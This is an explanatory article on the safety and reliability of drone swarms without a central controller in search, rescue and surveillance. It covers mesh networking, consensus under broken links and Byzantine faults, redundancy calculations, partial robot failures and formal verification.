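# Safety and reliability of drone swarms without a central controller in search and rescue and surveillance

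## What a drone swarm without a central controller is, and what can go wrong

A drone swarm is a group of drones, aircraft with no pilot on board, that coordinate to do one task. In a swarm without a central controller, each drone chooses its next move using its own sensors and messages from nearby drones. Engineers call this decentralised control. *Drone swarms*, an overview by the Swedish research institute RISE, lists uses in forest fires, collapsed buildings and searches over open sea, as well as in surveillance and infrastructure inspection.

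Suppose ten drones are searching a forest for a missing walker, each covering its own strip. Trees and hills block the radio in places, so at any moment some drones can reach the ground control station (the operators' computer and radio), some can reach only a neighbour or two, and some can reach nobody. Halfway down its strip, drone 4 runs low on battery and turns for home. If the ground station directs the search, it can send another drone to finish the strip, but only if it has received drone 4's report and can reach the replacement. Under decentralised control, drone 4 tells drones 3 and 5 how far it got, and they divide the rest between them without needing the ground station. But drone 9, which is out of range, may still have drone 4 recorded as searching, and drones 3 and 5 are now flying outside their original strips.

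### Four ways to control a group of drones

People use the word "swarm" for quite different designs, which fail in different ways. In one design, a ground station directs every drone. *Autonomous Navigation at the Nano-Scale* (2026), a survey of very small drones, describes the usual arrangement, in which an external PC plans the paths, avoids collisions and broadcasts each drone's next target position by radio. A computer that knows every position can plan precise paths, but the delay grows in proportion to the number of drones, until the radio channel fills up. *Sustainable Air-Ground Integrated Coverage Networks* (2026) also counts a swarm that takes its orders from one leader drone as centralised, which seems right, since losing that leader does the same damage as losing the ground station.

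In a pre-programmed fleet, no controller steers the drones in flight. In a light show run with Skybrush, a software system for such shows, each drone flies its own stored path and exchanges no messages with the others, though the operator keeps backup radio links for taking over any or all of them. Radio interference therefore hardly matters, but a stored path cannot respond to events. A pre-programmed fleet over the forest would complete nine strips and leave the rest of drone 4's strip unsearched. One event can also disable many drones at once, which is called common-cause failure. On 21 December 2024, an operator launched a 500-drone show at Lake Eola in Orlando, Florida, without sending out the file that held the final flight paths. The show's position was also 7 degrees out of line, which brought the virtual fence around the drones too close to the audience. Drones collided and fell,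 and one struck a child in the face and chest, according to the *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report* by the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents. Investigators and journalists often call these shows swarms, but they do not meet the definition above because the drones do not coordinate with each other.

Decentralised control usually runs over a mesh network, in which drones exchange radio messages directly and relay them for each other. *Intelligent Three-Level Learning Architecture for Autonomous UAV Swarms in Search-and-Rescue Operations* (Bychkov, 2026) describes a theoretical design of this type. Each group of drones keeps its own copy of a shared task board, and the groups bid for tasks in an auction with no auctioneer. If the network splits into parts that cannot exchange messages, each part elects its own leader. A decentralised swarm can therefore have leaders,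 as long as the drones can replace them. The copies of the task board may differ until contact returns, so two parts of the swarm can assign the same search strip.

Mixed designs make some decisions centrally and leave the rest to the drones. In a farmland surveying system, *Architecture for Multi-Unmanned Aerial Vehicles based Autonomous Precision Agriculture Systems* (2026), the ground station generates the mission and loads it onto every drone, and the drones then control its execution themselves. Designers combine central and local control because each has a weakness. According to *LAEI* (2026), a framework for swarms that must keep working through failures, central control is vulnerable to the loss of its central node, while purely decentralised control makes it hard to guarantee that the drones' local decisions will together accomplish the mission.

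Titles and labels are a poor guide to which design a swarm has. It is more useful to ask which decisions stop when a given link or computer fails. *Decentralized Multi-Robot Obstacle Detection and Tracking in a Maritime Scenario* (2026) describes drones that follow floating containers. Each drone detects and tracks objects itself and shares only compact summaries, which saves radio bandwidth. But a dedicated assignment node collects the combined tracks and gives each drone its target, so the design is mixed by the terms used here.

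### What the operator still does

Decentralised control removes much of the operator's work, but a swarm still needs an operator. *An LLM-based Framework for Human-Swarm Teaming Cognition in Disaster Search and Rescue* (2025) describes what manual control involves for a small task at one building. The operator has to find the coordinates, plan a route around obstacles for each of two drones, set up their sensors, choose a holding position and height for a third drone that relays the radio signal, and then watch all three and intervene where necessary. An operator doing this for ten drones would have little attention left for the search.

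In a decentralised swarm, the operator sets the search area and the priorities. Bychkov separates the operator's tasks from those the drones find themselves, such as checking a heat source, and gives the operator's tasks priority so that the drones' own tasks cannot displace them. Software may also take over some of the operator's role. In one simulated search in *UAVGENT* (2026), a supervising language model automatically enlarged the search region, and the drones adjusted their exploration to fit.

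People remain important when the swarm's next action depends on judging a sighting correctly. In one scenario in *Melding LLM and temporal logic for reliable human-swarm collaboration in complex scenarios* (2026), the operator corrected a misidentification that would otherwise have stopped the robots from completing a rescue of critically injured people. Such corrections need a radio link, but the case for decentralised control rests on the expectation that the link will sometimes fail. If a swarm keeps flying after a lost link, meaning the loss of radio contact with its operator or between its members, no one can correct its mistakes.

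### Why search and surveillance favour decentralised control

Drones used for search and surveillance often work where links to the ground are poor. Drones following a long coastline or border soon fly out of the ground station's range, and hills and trees shorten that range. A disaster may have knocked out the phone network. In a conflict, an opponent may jam the radio, and a message is then more likely to reach a drone a hundred metres away than a station several kilometres away.

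Operators of civilian swarms often control them over a mobile phone connection, according to Fraunhofer IIS's *Innovation From Above* (2026). Every message between two drones then goes through a central node, usually a phone mast, in what engineers call a star network. If an earthquake brings the mast down, the drones can no longer exchange messages, even when they are flying side by side. Researchers at the Fraunhofer Institute for Integrated Circuits (IIS) in Erlangen, Germany, are developing a mesh network to replace the star. Military mesh networks already exist, but they are expensive and bulky, and they suit only heavy drones. The Fraunhofer network can run over Bluetooth, which is cheap and uses little power.

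Every drone in the network sends out a short signal, called a heartbeat, at regular intervals to announce its presence. When two drones detect each other, each updates its table of known devices. By repeating this every few seconds, the drones build an almost complete picture of the network, although each has only partial information of its own. A message from drone 1 to drone 7 goes to drone 2, then to drone 3, and so on until it arrives. So far the researchers have shown this working in simulation. In June 2026 they were running laboratory tests with Bluetooth devices, and they expected to present a prototype in 2027. The project is good evidence of what a mesh is for, but it doesn't yet show how one performs over a real disaster area.

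A drone flying at 15 metres a second covers 45 metres between heartbeats three seconds apart, so a neighbour listed in its table may already be out of range. *A Review of AI-enabled Routing Protocols for UAV Networks* (Rovira-Sugranes, Razi and colleagues, 2021) notes that drones move faster and more freely than cars and fly further apart, and that the best route for a message can change while the message waits in a relay drone's queue. The review favours routing software that predicts where the drones will be. Relaying also drains a drone's battery, because the drone must stay awake to forward its neighbours' messages, and larger meshes are harder for operators to monitor, as Militarnyi's *What is a Mesh Network and Its Role in the Military* points out. Using several radio types at once helps against interference, so Fraunhofer IIS's *Mobile Mesh Networks* offers Bluetooth, Wi-Fi and a longer-range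 form of Wi-Fi in parallel, though a jammer that covers all the bands in use would still cut the drones' radio links.

When a mast falls, an alternative to using a mesh is to bring in a new mast. Fraunhofer FOKUS's *Connected in a Crisis* describes a project in which engineers at a sister institute put a 5G cell on a heavy-lift drone and demonstrated it at an airfield in Brandenburg. The flying cell also gives rescuers on the ground a broadband network, which a low-power Bluetooth mesh would not. But a swarm that depends on the cell again has a single point of failure.

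### Safety and reliability

A swarm is safe if nobody gets hurt, the drones do not collide, and they stay inside the area where they have permission to fly. It is reliable if it completes its mission, such as searching a forest or watching a coast. The two goals can conflict, though people often confuse them. A drone that lands as soon as it loses radio contact is about as safe as a drone can be, but it stops searching. If all ten drones over the forest follow that rule, the first radio outage ends the search, and the missing walker can die even though no drone did anything unsafe.

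Nancy Leveson, a software safety engineer, wrote in *Communications of the ACM* that equating reliability with safety is a basic misconception. Every component of a system can work exactly as specified and the way they interact can still cause an accident, so showing that each part is safe on its own doesn't show that the whole is safe. This matters for swarms because the interactions between drones produce the group's behaviour. Somebody also has to decide how much risk a mission is worth, since an organisation that only ever put safety first would never launch a spacecraft, as Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) observe in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*.

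A simulated search by Iannoli, Trotta and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Context and Communication in Distributed Agentic UAV Swarms*, shows failures of both reliability and safety. Each of ten drones used its own small language model to make mission-level decisions, with no internet connection or base station. The drones had to find and count moving people in an area of 200 by 400 metres. Each drone flew to the start of a 20-metre-wide strip, announced that it was ready, and waited for the other nine before starting. When the language models decided which messages to forward to which neighbour, forwarding took up so much of their effort that none of the 60 runs got past this opening step, and typically only four of the ten drones reported ready. This was a complete failure of reliability but posed little danger to anyone. When the drones instead forwarded everything to everyone, between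 70% and 85% of runs finished, depending on how many people there were to find. In most of the failed runs, the search went well enough but the flight did not end safely, because one or more drones failed to complete a required step in the last phase, such as landing or switching off the motors. Every run finished when fixed rules passed on only information likely to be new to the receiver.

Stopping is not always the safe choice. After the collisions in the Orlando accident, the pilot considered pausing the show but decided that continuing was safest for the audience, given the steps a pause involved and the paths of the drones still in the air. The remaining drones finished the show and landed without further incident. The safe action depends on where the other drones are, and a drone that has lost contact with its neighbours does not have that information.

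### The hazards of each mission

In both search and surveillance, drones can collide or crash onto people. To prevent collisions, drones keep a minimum distance from each other and from other aircraft, which aviation calls separation. According to Leveson, controllers most often cause accidents by acting on a wrong picture of the situation. In a decentralised swarm, each drone has its own picture, and any of them can be wrong. If two drones fly head-on towards each other at 15 metres a second each, they are 90 metres closer than they were when a three-second-old position report was sent. Giving each drone a separate strip reduces the danger, much as air traffic control keeps its sectors apart. But a swarm is most useful when a drone can leave its strip to cover for another, and the strips then no longer prevent collisions. Software can also weaken separation by treating it as one factor among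 several. The container-tracking system assigns targets by weighing the expected gain in information against distance and a penalty for poor spacing. A large enough gain can outweigh the penalty, unless another layer of the software enforces a hard limit.

During a search, drones fly over rescue teams and the people they are meant to help. The drone that injured the child in Orlando was a type that weighs about a kilogram. Ten drones flying for one hour spend as much time over people as one drone flying for ten hours, so using more drones does not by itself raise the risk for a given amount of searching. The added risk comes from failures that affect several drones, through a collision or a common cause.

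For a search, the worst hazard may be a sector wrongly recorded as searched, because nothing visible goes wrong. Search software often keeps a map of the probability that the missing person is in each cell of the area. *Maximizing Detection Probability in UAV Search Missions using Random-Key Optimizers* (2026) presents a route-planning method that lowers a cell's probability to near zero once a drone has visited it and found nothing. How far the probability should drop depends on how likely the camera was to spot the person. If the probability that the person is in the cell is p, and a pass would spot them there with probability d, then after a pass without a find the probability is p(1 − d)/(1 − pd). If p is 10%, it falls to about half a percent over open ground with d at 95%, but only to about 6% under thick trees with d at 40%, and the cell under the trees may still be one of the best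 places to look. If the person is there, a drone that records "near zero", or whose camera has failed without anyone noticing, steers every neighbour that receives the record away from them.

The opposite error happens when a drone crashes before it has passed on its results. *Scaling and Trade-offs in Multi-agent Autonomous Systems* (2026) studies this for underwater vehicles, some of which are lost while searching an area. The area a lost vehicle searched counts only if the vehicle had shared the result with another one. In the paper's illustration, threats reduced the coverage of a search pattern from 100% to 66%. Vehicles that shared information could rearrange their pattern after a loss. In the forest, another drone has to repeat the strip if the result was not shared. This takes extra time but does much less harm than a false record of a completed search.

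The most harmful failure in surveillance is a gap in coverage. This can happen when a drone leaves to change its battery and no neighbour moves over to cover its area, for example because a network split hid its departure. A search drone can return to a strip it missed, but a surveillance drone cannot go back to observe a boat landing that happened during a ten-minute gap.

Both missions are also less reliable when two drones track one person as two. In the simulation by Iannoli and colleagues, people walked or ran at 0.9 to 3.4 metres a second and could cross from one strip into the next. Drones that flew the same strips without cooperating counted some people twice, and the error grew roughly with the number of people. Sharing descriptions between drones reduced this error, but the software then merged some similar-looking people into one. Merging is more dangerous for rescuers, who may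 leave with someone still missing. The simulated task was easier than a real one because the weather was clear and the camera never missed a person in view. *Stable Multi-Drone GNSS Tracking System for Marine Robots* (2025) deals with the identity problem by choosing one drone as the reference and matching the others' sightings to its tracks by position. This works while the reference drone is in contact, but makes it a small central controller for this one purpose.

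### Assurance and safety cases

An operator who wants to fly ten drones over a forest has to convince other people, usually including a regulator, that hazards like these are under control. Rushby (2017), in *Assurance and Assurance Cases*, describes assurance as confidence that a system will work as required and will not cause harm, which covers both reliability and safety. A safety case is narrower. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Case*, using a definition from one of its defence standards, describes it as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a given application in a given operating environment. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) recounts how industry adopted the idea after disasters such as the Windscale reactor fire of 1957, the Flixborough chemical plant explosion of 1974 and the Piper Alpha oil platform fire of 1988. Because a safety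 case is specific to an application and environment, an argument that holds for ten drones over an empty forest, with a radio link that occasionally fails, does not automatically hold for the same drones over a town or for thirty drones over the same forest.

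## What theory says about agreement over broken links and about spare drones

Ten drones can divide a forest between them without a ground station only if they can agree on a decision by exchanging messages with their neighbours. Engineers call a procedure for reaching this agreement a consensus algorithm. They analyse it by drawing the swarm as a graph, with a dot for each drone and a line between any two drones that can exchange messages at that moment. The graph is connected if a message can travel from any drone to any other, directly or through other drones.

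### Agreement by averaging

The simplest consensus rule is to average. In each round, every drone replaces its value with the average of its own value and its neighbours' values. For a drone with d neighbours:

new value = (own value + sum of the neighbours' values) / (d + 1)

Suppose four drones fly in a row and must agree on a common heading. Each can communicate only with the drones next to it, so drones 1 and 4 have one neighbour each, and drones 2 and 3 have two.

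| Heading in degrees | Drone 1 | Drone 2 | Drone 3 | Drone 4 | Widest gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 30 | 60 | 60 | 90 | 60 |
| Round 1 | 45 | 50 | 70 | 75 | 30 |
| Round 2 | 47.5 | 55 | 65 | 72.5 | 25 |
| Round 3 | 51.3 | 55.8 | 64.2 | 68.8 | 17.5 |

In round 1, drone 2 averages 30, 60 and 60 and gets 50. Drones 2 and 3 started with the same heading, but their headings now differ because each received a message from a different end of the row. After that, the headings converge on 60 degrees, and the widest gap drops below 2 degrees in round 10. At one round a second, a drone flying at 15 metres a second covers 150 metres before the swarm agrees that closely.

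Drones with more neighbours have more influence on the result, so it is not always the plain average of the starting values. In the row, the weights are 2, 3, 3 and 2. If drones 2 and 4 swapped places, the swarm would settle on 63 degrees. Unequal weights hardly matter for a heading, but they would bias an estimate of, say, where a heat source lies.

How fast drones reach agreement depends on the shape of their network, and the usual measure of this effect is algebraic connectivity. Engineers calculate it from a square table called the Laplacian, which has one row and one column per drone. Each drone's number of neighbours goes on the diagonal, −1 goes wherever two drones have a link, and 0 goes everywhere else. The table's eigenvalues describe how quickly different patterns of disagreement die out. The smallest is always zero and corresponds to all drones already holding the same value.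 The second-smallest is the algebraic connectivity. It corresponds to the pattern of disagreement that lasts longest, and it is above zero only if the network is connected.

For four drones in a row, the algebraic connectivity is about 0.59. Adding a link between drones 1 and 4 turns the row into a ring and raises it to 2, and linking every drone to every other raises it to 4. Higher connectivity speeds up agreement. In a variant of the rule where each drone adjusts its value by a quarter of its difference from each neighbour, the most persistent disagreement shrinks in each round to 1 − λ/4 of its size, where λ is the algebraic connectivity. It shrinks to 85% in the row and 50% in the ring, and it vanishes in one round when all four drones are linked to each other. The row therefore needs more than four rounds to reduce the disagreement as much as the ring does in one.

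In *Reliability- and Connectivity-Constrained Age-of-Information Optimization for UAV Swarm IoT Data Collection*, Bafarassat and Coleri (2026) include algebraic connectivity in a swarm's objective. Their simulated drones collect readings from ground sensors and send them to a fusion centre. In each time slot, the software weighs the error in the centre's estimate of the readings against the swarm's connectivity, so idle drones move to where they keep the network connected. When the sensors were widely scattered, removing the connectivity term made the centre's data 4.8 times as old on average. The software also identifies bottleneck links. In the row of four drones, strengthening the middle link would help connectivity twice as much as strengthening either of the others.

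One program makes these choices for the whole swarm, so the scheme is centralised. Drones without a central controller would have to estimate the connectivity of the whole network from their neighbours' messages. Bafarassat and Coleri calculate connectivity from the average quality of each link, but a network that is connected on average can still be broken at a given moment. If ten drones fly in a row and each of the nine links works 95% of the time, independently of the rest, the row is connected only 63% of the time. The scheme therefore also sets a minimum reliability for every link.

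### When links come and go

A swarm can reach agreement without being connected at every moment. Jadbabaie, Lin and Morse (2003), in *Coordination of Groups of Mobile Autonomous Agents Using Nearest Neighbor Rules*, proved this for a model in which points move at the same speed and average their headings with those of any neighbours in range. Physicists had seen in simulations that such points end up moving in the same direction, but nobody had explained why they did so while their neighbours kept changing.

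In the theorem, time is divided into consecutive intervals, none longer than some fixed maximum. If the links that existed at any point during each interval together form a connected graph, all the headings converge to a common value. For example, suppose only one link between the four drones in a row works in each round, first 1–2, then 2–3, then 3–4, then 1–2 again. The network is never connected in a single round, but the combined graph of any three consecutive rounds is. After three rounds, headings of 30, 60, 60 and 90 degrees become 45, 52.5, 71.3 and 71.3 degrees. The widest gap is then 26 degrees, compared with 17.5 degrees if every link had worked throughout.

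The headings converge because an average never lies outside the range of the numbers that go into it, so the highest heading in the swarm cannot rise and the lowest cannot fall. Whenever the combined graph of links over an interval is connected, the rest of the swarm influences the highest and lowest headings. Because the intervals have a maximum length, only a limited number of different link sequences can occur within one, so progress toward agreement cannot keep slowing until it stalls.

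The theorem has limits that matter for a real search:

- It promises agreement eventually and sets no deadline. If the drones in the example made contact only once every three minutes, the three rounds would use up more than a third of a 25-minute flight.
- It assumes that the links will keep returning. Jadbabaie and colleagues deliberately left out how links depend on the drones' positions, and they note that a drone which starts too far from the others may never gain a neighbour. Nothing in the averaging rule keeps drones within radio range.
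- It ignores noise in the measurements, and it assumes that if drone 1 receives drone 2's messages, drone 2 also receives drone 1's. Radio links in the air often work better in one direction than the other, and outdoor tests have measured how many messages they lose.

Later work removed some of the restrictions. Jadbabaie and colleagues could not say whether agreement still follows if there are gaps between the connected intervals. *Multi-agent coordination using nearest neighbor rules* showed that it does, and that the intervals need no maximum length, provided that at every moment all future links combined form a connected graph. This condition is weaker, but it makes the time to agreement even less predictable. *Leader-following Consensus over Jointly Connected Switching Networks is Achievable* (2026) addresses a harder case where each member's state would grow exponentially without control,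 so errors grow while the links are down.

### When the swarm splits in two

If links do not return in time, the swarm's network is split, and no averaging rule can help. A drone cannot tell why a neighbour has gone silent. In 1982, Lamport, Shostak and Pease pointed out in *The Byzantine Generals Problem* that when members send ordinary unsigned messages, a failed link looks the same as a failed computer at the other end. A drone can only wait for a fixed time and then treat the neighbour as missing. To choose that time, designers need to know the maximum message delay and how far the drones' clocks can differ. Drones commonly set their clocks by satellite navigation, which a jammer may cut off along with the radio.

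Suppose the ten drones have twelve strips to search and start on strips 1 to 10. Drone 5 finishes its strip early and claims strip 11. Just afterwards, a ridge cuts off drones 1–5 in the west from drones 6–10 in the east. No drone has claimed strip 12. Drone 5 then develops a fault and lands with strip 11 barely begun. The western drones' maps show this, but only one of those drones has enough battery left for another strip. Two eastern drones are free, but their map still shows drone 5 searching strip 11.

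If each half waits for contact to return, the free drones hover and drain their batteries while strips 11 and 12 stay unsearched. If each half acts on its old map, the western drone and one of the eastern drones both search strip 12, which is unclaimed on both maps. The other eastern drone could search strip 11, but the strip is marked as taken on its map, so no drone searches it.

When drones are looking for the missing walker, searching a strip twice is a safer mistake than skipping it. To reduce the risk of skipping one, the drones can record "claimed" and "searched" separately. A strip becomes "searched" only when a drone reports that it has finished, and a claim expires if the drone that made it does not renew it within, say, five minutes. An eastern drone would then take over strip 11. If drone 5 had already finished the strip, the second search would take extra flying time but could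 still help. Under thick trees, where one pass has a 40% chance of spotting the walker, two independent passes have a 64% chance. Once contact returns, the two halves can easily combine their reports of finished strips by adding each other's to their own, but they have to settle any conflicting claims again.

Searching a strip twice can cause collisions, because drones from the two halves of a split swarm may enter it without knowing about each other. A cautious drone that is unsure whether a strip has been searched therefore has to treat it as both unsearched and occupied. One way to do both is to give every drone its own height before launch. With ten drones 5 metres apart in height, the lowest might fly at 40 metres and the highest at 85 metres. With the same camera, a person would then appear less than half as tall in the highest drone's pictures as in the lowest's, which lowers the chance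 of spotting them.

Computer networks often handle splits with a majority rule, under which only a group containing more than half the members may make new decisions. This prevents two groups from making conflicting claims. But if a swarm of ten drones splits five and five, neither half has a majority and all new assignments stop. The rule suits decisions that would be dangerous to make twice, such as who may enter a shared landing zone. It is a poor fit for surveillance because no drone can be assigned to fill a gap in coverage after such a split. In simulations, how swarms recover from a split depends on how far the two halves have drifted apart.

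### When a drone sends false information

The discussion so far has assumed that every message a drone sends is correct. In a Byzantine fault, a member sends wrong or contradictory information, whether by malfunction or by intent. The name comes from Lamport and colleagues' story of generals besieging a city who must agree on a plan by messenger, although some of them may be traitors.

In a swarm of three drones, A flies over strip 7 and, because of a fault, reports "searched" to B and "not searched" to C. When B and C exchange these reports, B finds that C received the opposite one. B would see exactly the same messages if A were working and C were misreporting what A sent. To be sure of following A whenever A is working, B must therefore accept "searched". By the same reasoning, C must accept "not searched". The two working drones disagree, and exchanging more messages cannot settle it.

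A fourth drone solves the problem. A sends its report to B, C and D, and each forwards what it received to the other two. All three hold the same three reports and take the majority, so they reach the same answer even if A sent them different reports. If A is sound and D is faulty, B and C each have two correct reports and one false one. Lamport and colleagues proved that a group needs at least 3f + 1 members to tolerate f faulty ones when messages are unsigned, so ten drones can tolerate three. The same bound holds if the members need only approximate agreement.

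Their method for reaching the bound uses up to (n − 1)(n − 2)…(n − f − 1) messages for n members to agree on one value, or 3,024 for ten drones and three faults. With no more than 3f + 1 members, it also needs a direct link between every pair, which a swarm spread over a forest rarely has.

Digital signatures make the task much easier. If no drone can forge another's signature, B and C can show each other what A signed and see that A contradicted itself. The sound drones can then agree however many others are faulty, as long as the sound ones form a connected network among themselves. Signatures do not make a report true. Lamport and colleagues note that a faulty input device may supply meaningless values and that their methods ensure only that every member uses the same ones. If drone 7's camera has failed and it signs a report that strip 7 is searched, the whole swarm will agree on a false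 record. No vote can correct this, because only drone 7 has flown over the strip. The swarm would have to send a second drone over at least part of it.

A single faulty drone can do even more damage when drones average values, such as headings. If drone 4's compass freezes at 90 degrees and it keeps broadcasting that number, the averaging rule will bring all four drones to 90 degrees. *Resilient Asymptotic Consensus in Robust Networks* (LeBlanc, Zhang and colleagues, 2013) studies a simple defence. Each drone has a preset number, F, of faulty neighbours to tolerate. In every round, it discards up to F of the highest values above its own and up to F of the lowest values below its own, then averages the rest. The rule requires no information about which neighbours are faulty or how the rest of the network is connected.

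The defence can prevent agreement. LeBlanc and colleagues give the example of eight members in two groups of four. Each member is linked to the other three in its group and to exactly two in the other group, which makes 20 of the 28 possible links. If one group starts at 30 degrees, the other starts at 90, and F is 2, every member receives two values from the other group and discards them as extreme. The groups never agree, even though no member is faulty. The network is well connected by the ordinary measure, since it would stay connected after losing any four members.

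LeBlanc and colleagues therefore introduced a different measure. A network is r-robust if, for any two separate groups within it, at least one group contains a member with r or more neighbours outside that group. The eight-member network is not 3-robust, because no member of either group has more than two outside neighbours. If no drone has more than F faulty neighbours, and each faulty drone sends the same false value to everybody, a (2F + 1)-robust network guarantees agreement. If the whole swarm has at most F faulty drones, a related condition, which counts how many members have enough outside neighbours, is necessary and sufficient for agreement. Ten drones that can all reach each other can withstand four faulty members that send everyone the same false value, but only three, the classic bound, if the faulty members send different values to different neighbours.

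The guarantee ensures only that the sound drones end up somewhere within the range of their own starting values, and a faulty drone can still choose where in that range. It also requires stronger network conditions than agreement does when all drones are sound. The proof for changing networks requires the network as a whole to be robust at certain moments, with a limit on the time between them, whereas the theorem of Jadbabaie and colleagues allows links from different moments to be combined. LeBlanc and colleagues simulated fourteen members, one of them hostile, and removed about half the links in nine rounds out of ten. The sound members still agreed, but more slowly. With plain averaging, the hostile member pulled them outside their starting range.

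Drones would struggle to check in flight whether their network is robust enough, because the definition of robustness covers every pair of non-overlapping groups. Ten drones have 28,501 such pairs, and thirty have about 100 trillion. *Resilient Consensus via Voronoi Communication Graphs* (2022) notes that the check is coNP-complete, a class of problems with no known fast general method. It therefore recommends looking for arrangements of robots that are guaranteed to be robust without a check. *Minimal Construction of Graphs with Maximum Robustness* (2025) looks for networks with the greatest possible robustness and the fewest links. Both approaches require the drones to hold a formation, which limits how far they can spread out to search.

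### How much spare drones help

Drones also fail in simpler ways, by running out of battery or losing a motor, and an operator can prepare for this by sending more drones than the mission needs. Suppose a search needs eight drones and each has a 95% chance of lasting the whole mission. Engineers call this a k-out-of-N system, and the chance of success is the sum, for every i from k to N, of

C(N, i) × p^i × (1 − p)^(N − i)

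where p is the chance that one drone survives and C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i drones from N. For ten drones, the chance that all survive is 59.9%, the chance that exactly nine do is 31.5%, and the chance that exactly eight do is 7.5%. Together these make 98.85%.

| Drones sent | Mission succeeds, independent failures only | Mission succeeds, with a 2% common cause | At least one independent failure |
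|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 66.3% | 65.0% | 33.7% |
| 9 | 92.9% | 91.0% | 37.0% |
| 10 | 98.85% | 96.9% | 40.1% |
| 12 | 99.98% | 98.0% | 46.0% |

The 95% chance of survival is an assumption, but a plausible one. Bjerknes and Winfield's *On Fault Tolerance and Scalability of Swarm Robotic Systems* uses an average of eight hours before a mobile robot fails, taken from a study that tracked thirteen robots over two years. At that rate, a robot would have a 95% chance of lasting 25 minutes. An operator would need figures for the specific drones and weather conditions. If the chance of survival were 90%, ten drones would succeed only 93% of the time.

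The third column adds a 2% chance of a common-cause failure that disables the whole swarm, which lowers the success rate for ten drones to 96.9%. Twelve drones reach 98.0%, and adding more cannot raise the rate above that, because a common cause disables the spares too. An operator with twelve drones would therefore gain more from looking for possible common causes of failure than from buying a thirteenth.

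The last column shows that flying spares makes at least one failure more likely, with a 46% chance for twelve drones against 40% for ten. Not every failure endangers people, since the calculation also counts a drone that flies home early with a weak battery. But if a fixed share of failures end in a crash, flying twelve drones produces 20% more crashes than flying ten for the same length of time. In the common-cause case, twelve drones may come down at once. Spares that fly along without shortening the search therefore add to the exposure to crashes. Keeping them on the ground until a drone fails avoids most of that added exposure, but delays the search while a replacement flies out.

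The calculation also assumes that the surviving drones can find each other and divide up the work. If a mission needs eight drones working together and ten healthy drones split into two groups of five, the mission fails.

### Drones that fail only partly

Engineers who favour swarms often argue that swarms tolerate faults by nature, since they have many similar members and no central part to lose. Winfield and Nembrini (2005), in *Safety in Numbers*, tested this claim on a swarm of wheeled laboratory robots that stay together by radio, move towards a beacon and surround it. They listed six possible robot faults and worked out how each would affect five swarm behaviours. Of the 30 combinations, 15 had no effect and nine had minor effects.

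The other six were serious, and the clearest case was a robot whose motors had failed but whose radio still worked. Its neighbours still treat it as a member and try to stay within range, so it anchors the swarm, slowing or stopping it. A robot that loses all power does much less harm, because the others drive around it. Winfield and Nembrini still concluded that the swarm was robust and that much of its fault tolerance "comes for free", but they added that safety-critical swarms would need specific protection against partial failures.

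Winfield and Nembrini also sketched a model in which a single anchor is enough to stop the swarm. If each robot has a 0.1% chance of becoming an anchor and a 10% chance of failing completely, the most reliable swarm has only three or four robots, because each additional robot is another possible anchor. They warned against reading much into this number, and the model is pessimistic, since the swarm sometimes pulled free of an anchor in their simulations.

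Bjerknes and Winfield measured the effect with ten small wheeled robots moving together towards an infrared beacon, in ten runs for each kind of failure. They timed how long the group took to leave the failed robots behind. Without any slowdown from the failure, this would have taken 328 seconds on average. It took 387 seconds when one robot failed completely and 879 seconds when one lost only its motors. When two lost their motors, the average rose to 1,279 seconds, and the swarm reached the beacon in only six of the ten runs. Healthy robots sometimes stayed behind with the failed ones.

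Larger swarms of this kind take longer to get clear of a failed robot because they move more slowly and have further to go. Bjerknes and Winfield calculated that this time grows in proportion to the number of robots, while a larger swarm also has failures more often. In their model, if each robot runs for eight hours between failures, a swarm of 40 has only a 50% chance of working, and a swarm of about 20 reaches 90% reliability. If each robot runs for 24 hours between failures, a swarm of about 70 reaches 90%. The exact figures are extrapolated from ten robots, but they are enough to refute the claim that adding robots always makes a swarm more reliable.

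How far this applies to drones depends on the task. Bjerknes and Winfield distinguish team work, where the result depends on robots interacting, from parallel work, which one robot could do alone and more robots only speed up. Searching separate strips is mostly parallel work, and a drone stuck hovering over one strip does not stop another drone from searching a different one. But drones that fly in formation, or that must stay close enough to relay each other's messages, are doing team work. A rule that keeps the network's connectivity above a minimum, like the one in Bafarassat and Coleri's scheme, could hold the whole swarm near a drone that cannot move.

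The usual reply is that a swarm can detect such members and exclude them. Winfield and Nembrini proposed this themselves, comparing it to an immune response. IRIDIA's *From Fireflies to Fault Tolerant Swarms of Robots* describes robots that flash their lights in step so that neighbours can notice when one has stopped working. This method suits robots that fail completely, which do less harm, but a robot with broken motors and working lights could go on flashing.

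In a 2016 doctoral thesis, Millard proposed a method better suited to partial failures. Each robot simulates its neighbours to predict what they should be doing, then compares the prediction with what it observes. A large difference counts as a fault, so the method would flag a robot that should be moving but isn't. *Anticipating Degradation* (2025) argues for acting even earlier, since many faults develop gradually. In almost all the cases tested, dealing with robots before they failed worked at least as well as waiting for them to fail.

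Excluding drones can also do harm, because gusty wind pushes drones off their predicted paths and a strict detector will mistake some healthy ones for faulty. If it wrongly excluded each surviving drone with a probability of 2%, the chance of still having at least eight of the ten would fall from 98.85% to 97.3%, about the same drop as a common-cause failure causes. Byzantine faults can also affect the group's decision about which drones to exclude. When two drones accuse each other, a third cannot tell from their messages alone which is right. Neighbours must still keep their separation from an excluded drone until it lands, and if they no longer trust the positions it broadcasts, they have to find it with their own sensors.

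## Formal proofs of swarm behaviour and separation

Winfield and Nembrini worked from a list of possible faults, which can miss a failure that needs an unusual sequence of events. A formal proof covers every sequence that a mathematical model of the swarm allows. Engineers use model checking to answer questions about the group, such as whether drones that lose contact always find each other again, and control barrier functions to prove that drones keep their separation.

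### Turning a swarm rule into a finite model

Researchers call group behaviour emergent if it arises from interactions between robots and is not programmed into any one of them. *On formal specification of emergent behaviours in swarm robotic systems* (Winfield, Sa and colleagues, 2005) described such behaviour in formal logic, probably for the first time. *Towards Temporal Verification of Swarm Robotic Systems* (Dixon, Winfield and colleagues, 2012) then checked alpha, a rule that keeps a swarm together. Under this rule, each robot drives forward and regularly uses radio to detect which others are in range. If it has too few neighbours, it turns round. When it has enough again, it turns in a random direction, which prevents the swarm from clumping.

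A real robot can be in infinitely many positions, which no computer can check one by one. Dixon and colleagues therefore put the robots on a small grid, starting with 5 × 5 squares. The grid wraps round, so a robot that leaves at the top comes back in at the bottom. Each robot faces north, south, east or west, moves one square at a time, and can detect robots in the eight squares around it. It is either driving normally or trying to get back to the swarm. Each state of the model records every robot's position, direction and mode, and the alpha rule determines which states can follow it.

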